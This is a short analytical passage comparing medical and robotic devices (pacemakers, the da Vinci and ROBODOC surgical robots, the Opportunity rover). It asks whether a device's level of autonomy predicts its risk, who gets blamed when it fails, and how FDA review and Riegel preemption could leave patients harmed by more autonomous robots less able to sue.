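Comparing machines that do the same job is more useful than comparing machines with different tasks. A pacemaker acts with no operator present, yet a dependent patient would die without it. The da Vinci is at or near the bottom of every autonomy scale, and patients have died after operations with it. Comparing the two proves little because their tasks are so different.

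Some of these comparisons suggest that autonomy adds risk. In the German trial, ROBODOC's patients had far more dislocations than patients whose surgeons worked by hand. Opportunity's accident suggests the opposite, because the rover would have sunk less deeply if it had been freer to measure its own progress and stop. Risk can also differ between devices with the same autonomy. Pacemakers' fallback modes all act without a person, but Boston Scientific's seems much more prone to withholding pacing than its competitors'. The choice of electrodes for sensing probably mattered more there than the level of autonomy.

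The level of autonomy predicts blame somewhat better. Inquiries start with the surgeon when a surgeon moves the instrument, as in Newcastle, and usually with the maker when an implant acts alone, as with Guidant. But Intuitive, whose robot only copies hand movements, had to face a new trial over its warnings, while the German court's ruling on ROBODOC, which cut by itself, depended on what the doctors had told the patient. A rule that tied blame to the level would also require agreement on what the level is, and Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues put most surgical robots at level 3, while Lee and colleagues put 86% of them at level 1.

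The FDA has so far put autonomous and hand-controlled surgical robots in the same risk class. Agler warns developers that this may change, because a moderate-risk device may need premarket approval if autonomy is added. The stricter review would help patients, but under *Riegel* it would also protect the maker from most lawsuits over the design. A patient injured by the more autonomous robot could therefore find it harder to sue its maker than a patient injured by a da Vinci.
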